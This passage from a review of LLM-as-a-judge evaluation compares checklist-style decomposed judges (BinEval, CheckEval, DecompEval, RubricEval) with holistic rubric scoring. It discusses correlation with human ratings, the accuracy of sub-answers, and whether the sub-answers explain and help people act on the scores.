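*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations for a method called BinEval. A model lists the requirements in the prompt that describes the task, turns each into yes/no questions, and groups the questions by dimension. In the bridge example, one requirement would be to tell commuters when the bridge reopens, and one question might be whether the summary gives a date. The instructions for writing questions stay the same for every task, and nobody has to write the seed questions that CheckEval needs. The judge answers each question independently, and a dimension's score is again the share of "yes" answers.

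With Claude as the judge, BinEval's average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.563. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog post about the paper, reports that BinEval led on coherence, consistency and fluency, while G-Eval with GPT-4 led on relevance. BinEval also had the best average on Topical-Chat. On QAGS, a collection of summaries that people have checked for factual consistency, its scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.604 with the human labels. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between two sets of scores is to a straight line. According to NotesByLex, BinEval narrowly beat G-Eval on QAGS.

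These comparisons are hard to interpret, mainly because the judges differ. BinEval's 0.563 with Claude is about 0.05 above G-Eval's 0.514 with GPT-4, a model from 2023. When Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval with 12 different judges, its average on SummEval ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, so a gap of 0.05 between results from different models is no evidence for either method. NotesByLex adds that BinEval also beat G-Eval and UniEval's single yes/no question when it used gpt-oss, a weaker open model. That would be better evidence if all three methods ran on the same model. The single question had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency, which isn't surprising, since most of the summaries are fluent enough to get a "yes".

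BinEval's strengths and weaknesses are more informative than its average score. The question "Is every statement in the summary supported?" divides easily into smaller checks, and a summary with one unsupported statement fails at least one of them. Relevance is harder to divide because it depends on which facts in a particular article matter most. CheckEval's general questions also fell short on relevance.

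### One rubric or many criteria

Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, in which the same models graded the same texts with and without decomposition. The five models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They scored one text at a time without a reference answer. In the holistic condition, the model received the experts' rubric and gave a score in a single call.

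The researchers broke the evaluation into parts in two ways. For school essays and for responses to harmful requests, another model turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and a program chose the weights. For two biology benchmarks, the judge checked one required element at a time, and the program added up the results. The table gives the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' score as a fraction of the scale, averaged over the five models, so lower is better.

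| Benchmark | What the judge scores | Error, single rubric | Error, split | Models for which splitting did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Persuasive essays by school students | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
| HarmBench | Whether a response carries out a harmful request | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |
| BioTAQ | Long answers to biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| TwistDNA | Attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |

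Decomposition did worse in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the choice of weights may partly explain this. The program chose the weights for the criteria trees to fit 85 synthetic texts, and Dev and colleagues suspect that these weights didn't suit real texts. Equal weights might have done better.

The measure of error also favours holistic scores on some tasks. HarmBench's labels add up three people's yes/no votes, so a clear refusal gets 0 and a clear success gets 3. A judge that averages nine sub-criteria will rarely give exactly 0 or 3, because a response usually passes some criteria and fails others. Its scores could put the responses in the right order and still have a large average error. CheckEval and BinEval have mostly reported rank correlations, which don't penalise such errors. A researcher needs accurate scores to count the harmful responses, but only the right order to pick the least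 harmful one.

The experts in BioTAQ had graded answers against lists of up to 22 required items, so splitting reproduced how they had arrived at their scores. But it mainly helped the weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.120 to 0.144. With only 48 answers, most of the differences on this benchmark could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt. That would also fit CheckEval's results, where the judges that were worst at giving ratings gained the most.

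### Checklists for uncertain cases

If a judge gives the same verdict every time, a checklist may be unnecessary. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested this idea with eight judges and six ways of generating checklists. Each judge first evaluated every item ten times without a checklist, reasoning before each verdict. The researchers then applied the checklist only where disagreement among the ten verdicts reached a set threshold. For example, if seven verdicts favour response A and three favour response B, the disagreement is 3, so the checklist is used if the threshold is 3 or less.

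Researchers tested the selective use of checklists on two tasks. In the first, judges chose the better response in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark that includes many responses designed to mislead a judge. Selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. In the second, judges rated 250 responses from InFoBench, a set of instructions with several requirements each, on a scale of 1 to 5. None of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference on this task.

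Furuhashi and colleagues also compared using no checklist with using each of the six kinds. In the pairwise task, using no checklist gave the worst result for six of the eight judges. If checklists made no difference, we would expect this for only about one of the eight judges, because there were seven options. In direct scoring, using no checklist was neither the best nor the worst option for any judge.

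The null result on InFoBench is weak evidence that checklists help with choosing but not with rating, because the two datasets also differ in how reliable their human labels are. LLMBar's annotators agreed on over 90% of pairs, while the experts who rated InFoBench's responses had correlations of only 0.353 on the easier half and 0.519 on the harder half. Even a substantial improvement in a judge would be difficult to detect with 250 ratings this noisy.

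No method of writing checklists was consistently best either. Using their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers removed one question at a time and checked whether the scores moved closer to the human ones. In checklists that had made the judge's scores worse, about 40% of the questions were harmful by this test, though usually only slightly. Yet people who read a sample of these harmful questions considered over 85% of them usable, and most of the usable ones matched criteria that people had written for the same task. A reasonable question can lower agreement with human ratings if the raters paid little attention to the requirement it covers.

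### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang's comparison, which earlier illustrated how splitting can miss omissions, is the most careful about keeping other things equal. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that is correct but leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang wrote four prompts with the same layout and a similar level of detail, each of which takes one call:

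- *Split the answer*: list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- *Holistic*: apply a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting anything.
- *Split the reference*: list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each.
- *Split both*: do both of these checks.

Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers each. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. For ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, the other candidate gave only half of them. For TruthfulQA, the other candidate was a false answer, typically a common misconception. The table shows how often three judges gave the right label.

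| Prompt | ASQA, Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Holistic | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

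A judge that labelled everything "supported" would get 50% on either dataset, so 55% on ASQA is very poor. Gemini Flash Lite recognised only 12.5% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 45.5% with the holistic prompt and 74.5% when it split the reference. One incomplete answer, to a question about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, is "December 6, 1865". This is the correct date of ratification, so a judge that checks this one claim will find it supported. The reference also covers the amendment's passage, but the judge doesn't check for that because its list of claims comes only from the answer.

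Zhang ran the prompts on four judges, and the first two prompts on Sonnet 4.6 as well. Across the four judges, the holistic prompt beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points on ASQA. It also won by 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI, where the correct answer is a list and the incomplete candidate has half of it. On TruthfulQA, splitting the answer won by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges. The errors in TruthfulQA are misconceptions, which are false claims that a check of the answer's claims should catch.

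Zhang then tested whether the ASQA result came from an incidental feature of the prompts. On 50 of the candidates, Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 78% with each of three wordings of the split-the-answer prompt, including one that explicitly asked about completeness. Its accuracy was 88% to 94% with three wordings of the holistic prompt. Limiting the output to 128, 256 or 512 tokens didn't change which prompt was more accurate.

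Zhang also tested the holistic rubric with the judge reporting its findings under the headings of the split-the-answer prompt (claims, supported claims and unsupported claims). Accuracy fell from 88% to 80% for Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 62% for GPT-4.1, close to the 78% and 58% from splitting the answer. Unlike the original holistic format, the new one had no field for missing points, so the loss may come more from having nowhere to record omissions than from listing claims. The difference is only four or five candidates per judge, so this needs a larger test.

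The ranking of the prompts also depends on what the label means. Zhang labelled 60 candidates and counted nine incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported because they contained no errors. By these labels, splitting the answer was best for all three judges and splitting the reference was worst, although splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt by only one or two candidates. One person's labels can't establish which prompt is better in general, but they show that a different standard can reverse the order.

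### What carries over to judges without references

Zhang's percentages don't apply directly to reference-free judges, because all these prompts include a reference. But the explanation for them, that a judge can't find omissions without a list of what the summary should contain, still applies.

That list is harder to get without a reference. ASQA's references contain exactly the points a complete answer should cover, while a news article contains many details that a good summary leaves out. A judge that split the article and required every claim would fail every summary, so it would first have to decide which claims are important, and a mistake there would affect every later answer. Zhang saw a mild form of this problem on model-written answers. The judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, partly because many good answers didn't cover everything in the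 reference.

*Thomson* (2026) offers a favourable example from law, though it isn't reference-free either. Its judge extracts criteria for each question from an expert's answer and uses separate prompts to check precision (whether the response's content is correct) and recall (whether it covers what it should). An ordinary holistic judge's ratings correlated at only about 0.35 with those of four legal experts, and the decomposed judge closed most of the gap. However, the criteria contain what an expert thought the answer should include, and the holistic judge's correlation may have been low partly because it lacked that information.

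### Other explanations for the gains

That last problem is common. Checklists give a judge information as well as dividing its work. In one of Furuhashi and colleagues' methods, GPT-4o writes questions with possible answers in mind. One was "Did the response simplify the derivative correctly to 4x + 5?" The question contains the solution, so a 7-billion-parameter judge can answer it without knowing any calculus. In such cases the judge effectively has a reference answer, and any improvement could come from GPT-4o's mathematics rather than from dividing the task.

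More detail in the prompt doesn't reliably help by itself, though. Dev and colleagues also had a model rewrite each rubric to be more specific and structured, then used the new rubric in a single call. This made little difference on essays and more than tripled the average error on HarmBench, from 0.119 to 0.454. Shorter additions can be more useful. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, added one sentence about what to focus on for each type of task, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are valid. GPT-5.4's accuracy at picking the best of four responses rose by 3.0 percentage points.

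To separate the effect of the information in the questions from the effect of answering them one by one, researchers can give a holistic judge the same questions as guidance and ask for one verdict, as Asgari and colleagues did with their ten general checks. Those checks were too strict, so their experiment mostly tests the rule for combining answers, but the comparison would be worth repeating with good questions.

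Decomposition may also improve accuracy because it uses more computation. Holistic ratings are noisy, and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that at least one in five differed from the score the same judge gave most often over ten attempts. Averaging reduces this noise whether the answers come from different questions or from the same question asked repeatedly. Lail, who works for a company that sells evaluation tools, asked GPT-5.4 for eight ratings of each response instead of one and used the mean. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points from 71.7% without decomposition.

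Much of that gain came from breaking ties. Lail counted a tie as an error, and ties fell from 353 to 77 out of 1,753 questions, which is more than enough to account for the whole improvement. A checklist also makes ties less likely, because the share of "yes" answers to 25 questions has 26 possible values, while a rating from 1 to 5 has only five. CheckEval's comparison with G-Eval left out the probability weighting, so some of CheckEval's lead may come from having fewer ties.

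Extra computation can't explain all the differences in accuracy. In Zhang's experiment, splitting the answer used 65 to 81 more tokens per call on ASQA than the holistic prompt and was less accurate. Splitting both the answer and the reference used more tokens than splitting the reference alone and was also less accurate on ASQA. In Furuhashi and colleagues' pairwise test, the judges without checklists voted ten times per pair, so the advantage of checklists wasn't simply that of repeated answers over a single one.

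Some decomposed judges, such as HD-Eval and SESSE, also learn from human labels that the holistic judge is not given. Marcheggiani and colleagues reported in September 2026 that decomposition gave no gain over a fair baseline, and they attributed earlier gains to the use of human labels. HD-Eval's results on hotel descriptions are consistent with this, since it beat a holistic rating only with learned weights.

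BinEval also has a version that uses labels. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b rewrote its own evaluation prompt after seeing where its answers disagreed with human ratings, and its correlation for fluency rose by 0.119. In another, a stronger model's answers replaced the human ratings, and the correlation for consistency rose by 0.136. Relevance didn't improve in either case. These gains are several times what DecompEval got from its sub-answers, so it matters whether a published result comes from before or after such tuning. But CheckEval and DecompEval use no human ratings to build or weight their questions, so labels can't explain why they did better than their holistic counterparts.

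The best-supported explanation is that whether decomposition helps depends on how closely the parts the judge scores match what the human label measures. This accounts for the reversal between ASQA and TruthfulQA, for BinEval's good results on consistency and poor ones on relevance, and for BioTAQ, where experts had graded by items and splitting helped some models. It also fits the results on the PERSUADE essays, which experts had graded with a single holistic score. Apart from Zhang's small set of personal labels, none of these studies set out to vary the match while keeping the task the same, so the explanation is still partly post hoc.

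### What each side can claim

Proponents of decomposition can fairly claim that it helps weak judges on many tasks and is a good way to check factual consistency. There is also decent evidence that a checklist helps a judge choose between two responses, at least when some are misleading. Higher agreement between judges, which CheckEval also produced, adds little evidence that decomposition makes scores more accurate. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which presents a set of unsolved biomedical questions, reports that a fixed checklist raised the correlation between different judges' scores from 0.35 to 0.82, but leaves the comparison with human experts to future work.

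Sceptics can argue that a strong judge with a good rubric is hard to beat, and that many published comparisons set a decomposed judge against a weak alternative. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey generally favourable to detailed rubrics, concedes that decomposition "is not universally superior". Still, splitting sometimes helps. On ASQA, splitting the reference clearly beat the holistic prompt with all three judges, using 28% to 29% more tokens. None of these comparisons used the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may need sub-questions even less or may answer them much better.

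A more decisive experiment would be fairly cheap. Take a checklist of 25 questions that nobody has tuned on human ratings, and have one judge score the same texts in four ways:

| Condition | What the judge does | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives one rating, using a good rubric | – |
| 2 | Gives 25 ratings with the same rubric, which a program averages | More computation and a finer scale |
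| 3 | Does the same with the 25 questions added to the rubric as guidance | The information in the questions |
| 4 | Answers the 25 questions separately, and a program takes the share of "yes" answers | Splitting the judgement |

If most of the improvement appears between the first and second rows, users should ask for more ratings. If it appears between the second and third, they should write better rubrics. Only an improvement in the last row would justify splitting the evaluation for accuracy, and it would be worth checking separately for consistency and relevance, where existing results differ most.

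## Whether the sub-answers are correct and explain the score

Decomposition may be useful even when it doesn't make the score more accurate, because the sub-answers show where the score came from. If the bridge summary gets seven out of eight and the only "no" is about the reopening date, the writer knows what to fix. This works only if the "no" is correct, the score depends on it, and a person can use it. A judge can meet any one of these conditions without the others. It could answer every sub-question correctly and then ignore the answers when scoring, or compute its score strictly from answers that are mostly wrong.

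### DecompEval's sub-answers

Ke and colleagues took 200 sub-questions from each Topical-Chat dimension and had three graduate students answer them, using the same text and context as the model. The students' majority answer counted as correct, and DecompEval matched it more than 70% of the time on each of the four dimensions with results (naturalness, coherence, groundedness and understandability).

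That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the students answered "yes". If they did so for 70% of the sub-questions, always answering "yes" would be right 70% of the time. A whole explanation is also less likely to be entirely correct than a single answer. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both sub-answers right in 56% of two-sentence replies, and all three right in 42% of three-sentence replies.

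The errors mostly involved generic remarks such as "That is true", first-person sentences ("I think ...") and elliptical sentences. Generic remarks were the most common on coherence and groundedness, while first-person sentences were more frequent on naturalness and understandability. DecompEval usually accepted both kinds because they rarely contradict the conversation. The students tended to mark them down, because a generic remark adds little and a first-person sentence may bring in something irrelevant. Many of the errors were therefore undeserved "yes" answers. For someone looking for faults, these are worse than undeserved "no" answers, which at least point to a sentence they can check.

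One of the paper's examples seems to contain such a mistake. In the conversation about the crab feast, DecompEval answers "no" for the sentence that asks about a concert but "yes" for the next sentence, "I heard flasher will perform there." "There" refers to the concert, so if the question about the concert doesn't fit the conversation, the follow-up doesn't either.

### RubricEval

DecompEval's model is small and old, and its sub-questions are only about sentences. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of single yes/no answers. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a response and one requirement, and the judge decides whether the response meets the requirement. The requirements come from six existing benchmarks, whose creators wrote or checked them by hand. Nine open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote the responses, so the failures are ones models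 really make.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the response meets and its accuracy on those it doesn't. A judge that always outputs "yes" gets 50%.

| Judge | Easy set (2,034 items) | Hard set (1,452 items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
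| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, does only slightly better than chance on the hard set. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, reach only about 65% even on the easy set. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so judges available at the end of 2026 may well do better.

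These results depend heavily on how Pan and colleagues chose the items and their labels. They started with 20,685 requirements and used other language models to sort them:

1. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1) answered all the questions about a response in one prompt. The researchers discarded every item on which the four agreed.
2. The same judges answered the remaining questions one at a time and gave reasons. Items on which they now agreed became the easy set, with the shared answer as the label.
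3. For items still in dispute, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Items on which these two agreed became the hard set, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Only about a sixth of the items were kept, and four strong judges had disagreed on every one of them, even the "easy" ones. Accuracy on an ordinary checklist should therefore be a good deal higher than in the table. In a separate sample with human labels, the four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed.

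The procedure also makes some comparisons between judges unfair. The top scorer on the hard set, o3, helped set its labels. Its accuracy was 84.8% there and 79.9% on disputed items with human labels, although these were different items. DeepSeek-R1 also helped set the labels but got only 73.6%, so taking part didn't guarantee a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were at a disadvantage because they were among the four original judges. An item could enter the hard set only if at least one of those four disagreed with the final label, so on these items their answers matched the labels at most 75% of the time on average. This selection partly explains the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't one of the four.

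Two people then labelled a random sample of 160 items, and their answers matched the benchmark's labels 85.0% of the time. A judge that always agreed with these two people would score only about 85%, so differences near the top of the table mean little.

Judges also differ in what they get wrong. GPT-4o correctly judged only 61.3% of requirements on ordering, such as listing items from oldest to newest, while gpt-oss-120b correctly judged 94.7%. These two judges and two others all scored 82% or lower on whether a response kept to an assigned role, but people may also disagree about whether it did. For requirements on length, order or format, an ordinary program is often a safer choice than any language model.

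### One question at a time

A checklist judge can answer all its questions in one call or use a separate call for each. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample from both sets, with the judge reasoning before it answered.

| Items | GPT-4.1, all at once | GPT-4.1, one per call | Qwen2.5-32B, all at once | Qwen2.5-32B, one per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.4% | 82.2% | 69.9% | 77.4% |
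| Easy | 79.8% | 95.7% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| Hard | 59.0% | 63.2% | 57.6% | 62.8% |

They suggest that a judge answering many questions at once may overlook some or let one interfere with another. This is plausible, but the way they built the benchmark favours separate calls. It includes only items on which four judges disagreed when they answered all the questions at once. The labels of the easy set are the answers the judges gave when asked one question at a time, and GPT-4.1 was one of those judges. Its 95.7% therefore mostly shows that it gave the same answers again.

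Qwen2.5-32B is a better test because it had no part in the labels, and it also gained about 11 points on the easy set and 5 on the hard set. Results on the hard set are less consistent than the average suggests, since answering all at once did better in three of the eight comparisons (two judges on four types of instruction). Measuring how much separate calls help on ordinary checklists would require a random sample of items with human labels.

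The answer matters because separate calls are expensive. A 25-question checklist could take anywhere from one call to 25.

Reasoning before answering also helped, by 7 to 9 points in every condition. Wang and colleagues found that explanations often made ratings worse, but checking whether a response meets a stated requirement is a different task from rating it. The judge has to find the relevant passage, and becoming certain does no harm when the answer is only "yes" or "no".

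Both changes also brought the judges' scores closer together. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 scored the same set of responses from one small model. When they answered everything at once without reasoning, the average share of requirements met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. The choice of judge could still change a published score more than many improvements to a model would.

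### Judges that are stricter than experts

DecompEval's judge was too lenient, but other judges have been too strict. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using checklists taken from published papers as the reward. They then compared its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three machine-learning experts graded each plan against ten checklist items, and three language models graded the same items.

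| Judge | Items the experts passed: judge also passed | Items the experts failed: judge also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |
| GPT-5 | 22–29% | 95–98% |

The ranges cover the two models' plans. All three judges failed nearly everything that the experts failed, but also most of what the experts passed.

Much of this probably comes from different standards rather than mistakes. The judges had to check each item against seven general guidelines, including whether the relevant part of the plan was detailed, well justified and no more expensive than necessary. A single violation failed the item. The experts usually passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. If a plan says only "we will control for confounders", an expert might pass it and a judge might fail it for being vague, and both decisions would be reasonable.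 But a user who reads a judge's "no" as "the plan doesn't address this" would be misled.

A judge this strict can still rank texts usefully. Let *p* be the share of items that the experts pass, *s* the share of those that the judge also passes, and *f* the share of items failed by the experts that the judge passes. The judge's average score is then

*f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

If *s* and *f* are fixed and *s* is larger, the expected score rises with *p*, even if most of the sub-answers are wrong by the experts' standard. A good correlation with human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the sub-answers are right.

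The figures from Goel and colleagues also imply that the experts' majority passed about 78% of items for the original model and 84% for the trained one, while GPT-5 passed about 18% and 25%. Both therefore show an improvement of 6 to 8 points. But if *s* and *f* had been the same for both sets of plans, GPT-5's score would have risen by only about 1 point. Most of the rise came from GPT-5 passing more of the items that the experts would have passed anyway, so the experts' item grades don't reflect it. Training may have caused this by making the plans more specific.

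GPT-5 agreed with the experts much more about which plan was preferable overall (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than about individual items (about 0.10). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the preference prompt resembled the experts' instructions and the item prompt added the seven guidelines. Still, GPT-5's overall verdict was clearly more trustworthy here than its judgments of individual items.

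The judges also agreed more on concrete questions than on subjective ones. Agreement between two judges was 0.57 to 0.63 when they checked whether a plan covered everything in an item, but 0.20 to 0.35 when they checked for overlooked flaws or a weak rationale. Splitting an evaluation into parts doesn't remove the subjective questions, so some answers on a checklist will be much less reliable than others.

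### Two grades or three

Some of the disagreement between judges and experts is about items that a text only partly satisfies. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a middle grade helps. The benchmark has 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three AI research agents answered each request, and nine annotators graded the 303 reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the same reports on each criterion as "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied".

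They measured agreement with macro F1. For each grade, F1 combines how often the annotators agree when the judge gives that grade with how often the judge agrees when the annotators give it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all grades, and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without making the grades more informative. But the two-grade results come from the original answers, with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Merging two grades removes every disagreement between them and creates no new ones, so higher agreement was almost guaranteed. A fairer test would ask both judges and annotators for a "yes" or "no" from the start.

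Partial credit raised each agent's score by 6 to 8 points and left their order unchanged, so it isn't needed for ranking these three agents. It may still help someone revising a report, because adding a missing detail to a paragraph is a different task from writing the paragraph.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding a few short examples to each criterion raised two-grade agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. If so, some of the judges' answers may have been correct for the rewritten criteria, which no longer matched what the annotators had in mind. Anyone who uses a model to expand a checklist, as CheckEval does, should check that the expanded questions keep the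 original meaning.

### Whether the answers determine the score

When the score is the share of "yes" answers, the answers determine it, and a user who disagrees with one can change it and recompute the score. Under an all-must-pass rule, the answers also determine the verdict, but several may share responsibility for it, and Shapley values can divide that responsibility among them. In both cases, the answers themselves are unexplained. A user can see that a summary lost a point for grammar, but not why the judge thought the grammar was bad.

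When a judge takes its score from a final question, as DecompEval does, the sub-answers are not guaranteed to explain that score. Removing DecompEval's sub-answers lowered its correlations with human ratings only slightly. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, change one sub-answer in the prompt from "no" to "yes", and measure how much the score changes.

The closest evidence comes from fact-checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges a claim with evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough information. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods, so the dataset's label is "conflicting". A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of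 0.96.

In one experiment, four judges first listed the evidence for and against each claim. They then received the claim, the evidence and their own list in a new prompt, and gave a verdict. The instructions included a rule against reducing a conflicting case to "refuted" and three worked examples, all with the answer "conflicting". The table covers about 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. A one-sided verdict is "supported" or "refuted".

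| Judge | One-sided verdicts, no list | One-sided verdicts, after listing | One-sided verdicts that went against items on the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

Listing the evidence had some influence, since three of the four judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts afterward. But when GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still gave a one-sided verdict, they had usually listed evidence against it, typically two items. Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often in general. On claims whose evidence pointed only one way, it wrongly gave that answer 20% of the time after listing, compared with 9% before.

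A separate check suggests that these two judges could detect the conflict without a list. Xu asked them in a new prompt whether some of the evidence supported the claim and some refuted it, and required a quotation for each side. They answered yes for 66% and 62% of the conflicting claims on which they had given a one-sided verdict. For claims they had correctly judged supported or refuted, the figures were 8% and 12%. The other two judges failed a preliminary test of this method, so their results are harder to interpret.

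A judge that overrules an item on its list isn't necessarily wrong, because it may have listed a weak counterargument and rightly dismissed it. The dataset's labels don't establish whether the judge was right. When two reviewers applied the same written standard to 20 claims, one chose three as conflicting and the other chose two, with none in common. But a verdict can depart from the list whether or not it is correct, so a reader who saw only the list couldn't reliably have predicted the verdict. The same could happen with a judge of text quality that answers sub-questions and then gives a free verdict, though not necessarily at the same rate.

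Wang and colleagues point out that a judge becomes nearly certain once it has written its reasoning. The same was true of gpt-oss-120b, which gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in each of 279 responses. These responses came from a different hosting service than the main results, and although the prompts were identical, the verdicts matched those in the main results on only 78% of the claims. A user who reruns a judge on another service to understand its verdict may therefore get a different verdict.

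A fixed rule for combining the sub-answers ties the verdict to them, but in Xu's test it made the verdicts much less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each claim into smaller ones and decided whether the evidence supported each, refuted it, did both or was insufficient. The rule then returned "supported" only if the evidence supported every part that mattered, and "refuted" only if it refuted every such part. On 100 claims with one-sided evidence, the rule was right 39% of the time, compared with 78% for the majority verdict of a three-model panel. Some of the gap may come from comparing one model with three. Xu attributes the drop to the rule, which could not weigh a minor part of a claim against its main point.

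A weighted sum can count the main point more heavily, and Li and colleagues found that it usually beat asking the model for an overall score. It's therefore a better choice than a strict rule if the score should follow from the answers. If the judge has to give a free verdict, it should at least give a reason for each "no" it overrules, so that a person can check the reason.

### Whether the answers help people find faults

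Very few studies have tested whether sub-answers help the people who read them. Ke and colleagues asked their three graduate students to rate how well the sub-questions and answers explained DecompEval's scores, from 1 (hardly) to 3 (comprehensively). The average ratings ranged from 2.67 for understandability to 2.84 for naturalness. The explanations seemed helpful to the students, but the students didn't have to find a fault or predict a score, and they didn't compare the sub-answers with any other explanation. They also gave these high ratings even though, by their own majority vote, up to 30% of the answers were wrong.

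*Evalet* (2025) comes closer to testing usefulness. Its tool divides each text into fragments and describes what each fragment does for or against a criterion. In a study, ten practitioners found 48% more cases in which the evaluation didn't match their own judgement when they used the tool than when they used holistic scores. This is encouraging, because catching a judge's mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. But the sample is very small, and the tool displays descriptions of fragments across many texts at once, which is quite different from giving a list of yes/no answers.

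Someone revising a text most needs to know how often a "no" points to something worth fixing. The item grades from Goel and colleagues imply that when one of their judges failed an item, the experts' majority had also failed it only a fifth to a third of the time. Some of the other failures may have been fair criticism by a stricter standard, but a researcher with limited time would have to sort through them. The judges in that study listed which guidelines each item had violated, which would make the sorting easier than a bare "no" would.

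A better study would plant known faults in a set of texts and ask people to find them. Some would see only the score, some would see the score with correct sub-answers, and some would see the score with sub-answers that include a few mistakes. The mistakes matter because a wrong "yes" could make people less likely to find a fault than having no checklist.

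## Generalisation to new dimensions and tasks

A judge that scores news summaries well may score descriptions of hotel rooms badly. Nobody can collect human ratings for every quality and every kind of text, so developers want judges that also work on unfamiliar ones. An untrained judge ought to have an advantage here because it has no training examples to overfit. Ke and colleagues made this one of their two main arguments for DecompEval, alongside its readable sub-answers. They tested it by comparing DecompEval with UniEval, the trained metric that beat it on most of the standard dimensions.

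### How UniEval learned its dimensions

UniEval answers the same kind of yes/no question as DecompEval and computes its score from the same ratio of probabilities, but its model, T5-large, was first trained to answer the questions on synthetic examples. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* describes 30,000 examples for each dimension, half good and half bad. The good ones were texts from an existing corpus, such as the reference summaries of news articles. A program made the bad ones by altering good texts in a way meant to lower their quality on one dimension.

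| Dimension | How the program makes a bad summary |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replaces one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Relevance | Replaces several sentences in the same way |
| Consistency | Swaps in an antonym, a different number or a different name, or cuts part of a sentence |
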